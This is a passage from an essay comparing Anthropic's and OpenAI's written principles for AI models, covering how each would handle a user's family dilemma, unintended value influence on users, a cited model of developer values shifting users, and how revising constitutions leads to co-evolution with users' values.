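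If the woman asked whether she must take her father in, a model following either document would probably set out several considerations and leave the decision to her. The documents differ more in what a model is supposed to notice. Anthropic's has Claude consider whether she is relying on it too much and whether she has other support. OpenAI's rule on moral questions is mainly about giving her a fair account of the possible answers.

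Neither approach fully addresses influence that nobody intends. A model with no agenda may mention boundaries slightly too often, and trying to be balanced may not correct this, because its sense of balance came from the same training as its bias. Rules alone won't reveal such a bias. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

Written principles also have their own influence. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model with a fixed set of developers' values that pulls on every assistant. If E is constant, this pull is as strong as the assistant's learning from its user (0.1), and the other numbers are unchanged, the user settles 60% of the way from E to the developers' values. Unlike the displacement caused by a shock, which slowly fades, this one is permanent, and it moves everyone with such an assistant toward the same point.

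Real constitutions are less rigid than that fixed point. Askell and colleagues say they don't mean a fixed set of correct values when they speak of good values, and they expect to revise their constitution as their understanding improves. Revision lets a company correct its mistakes, but it also lets users' changing values influence the standard for the next model. To avoid co-evolution, a company would have to ignore what people learned from living with its models, even if they learned that the company's principles were wrong.
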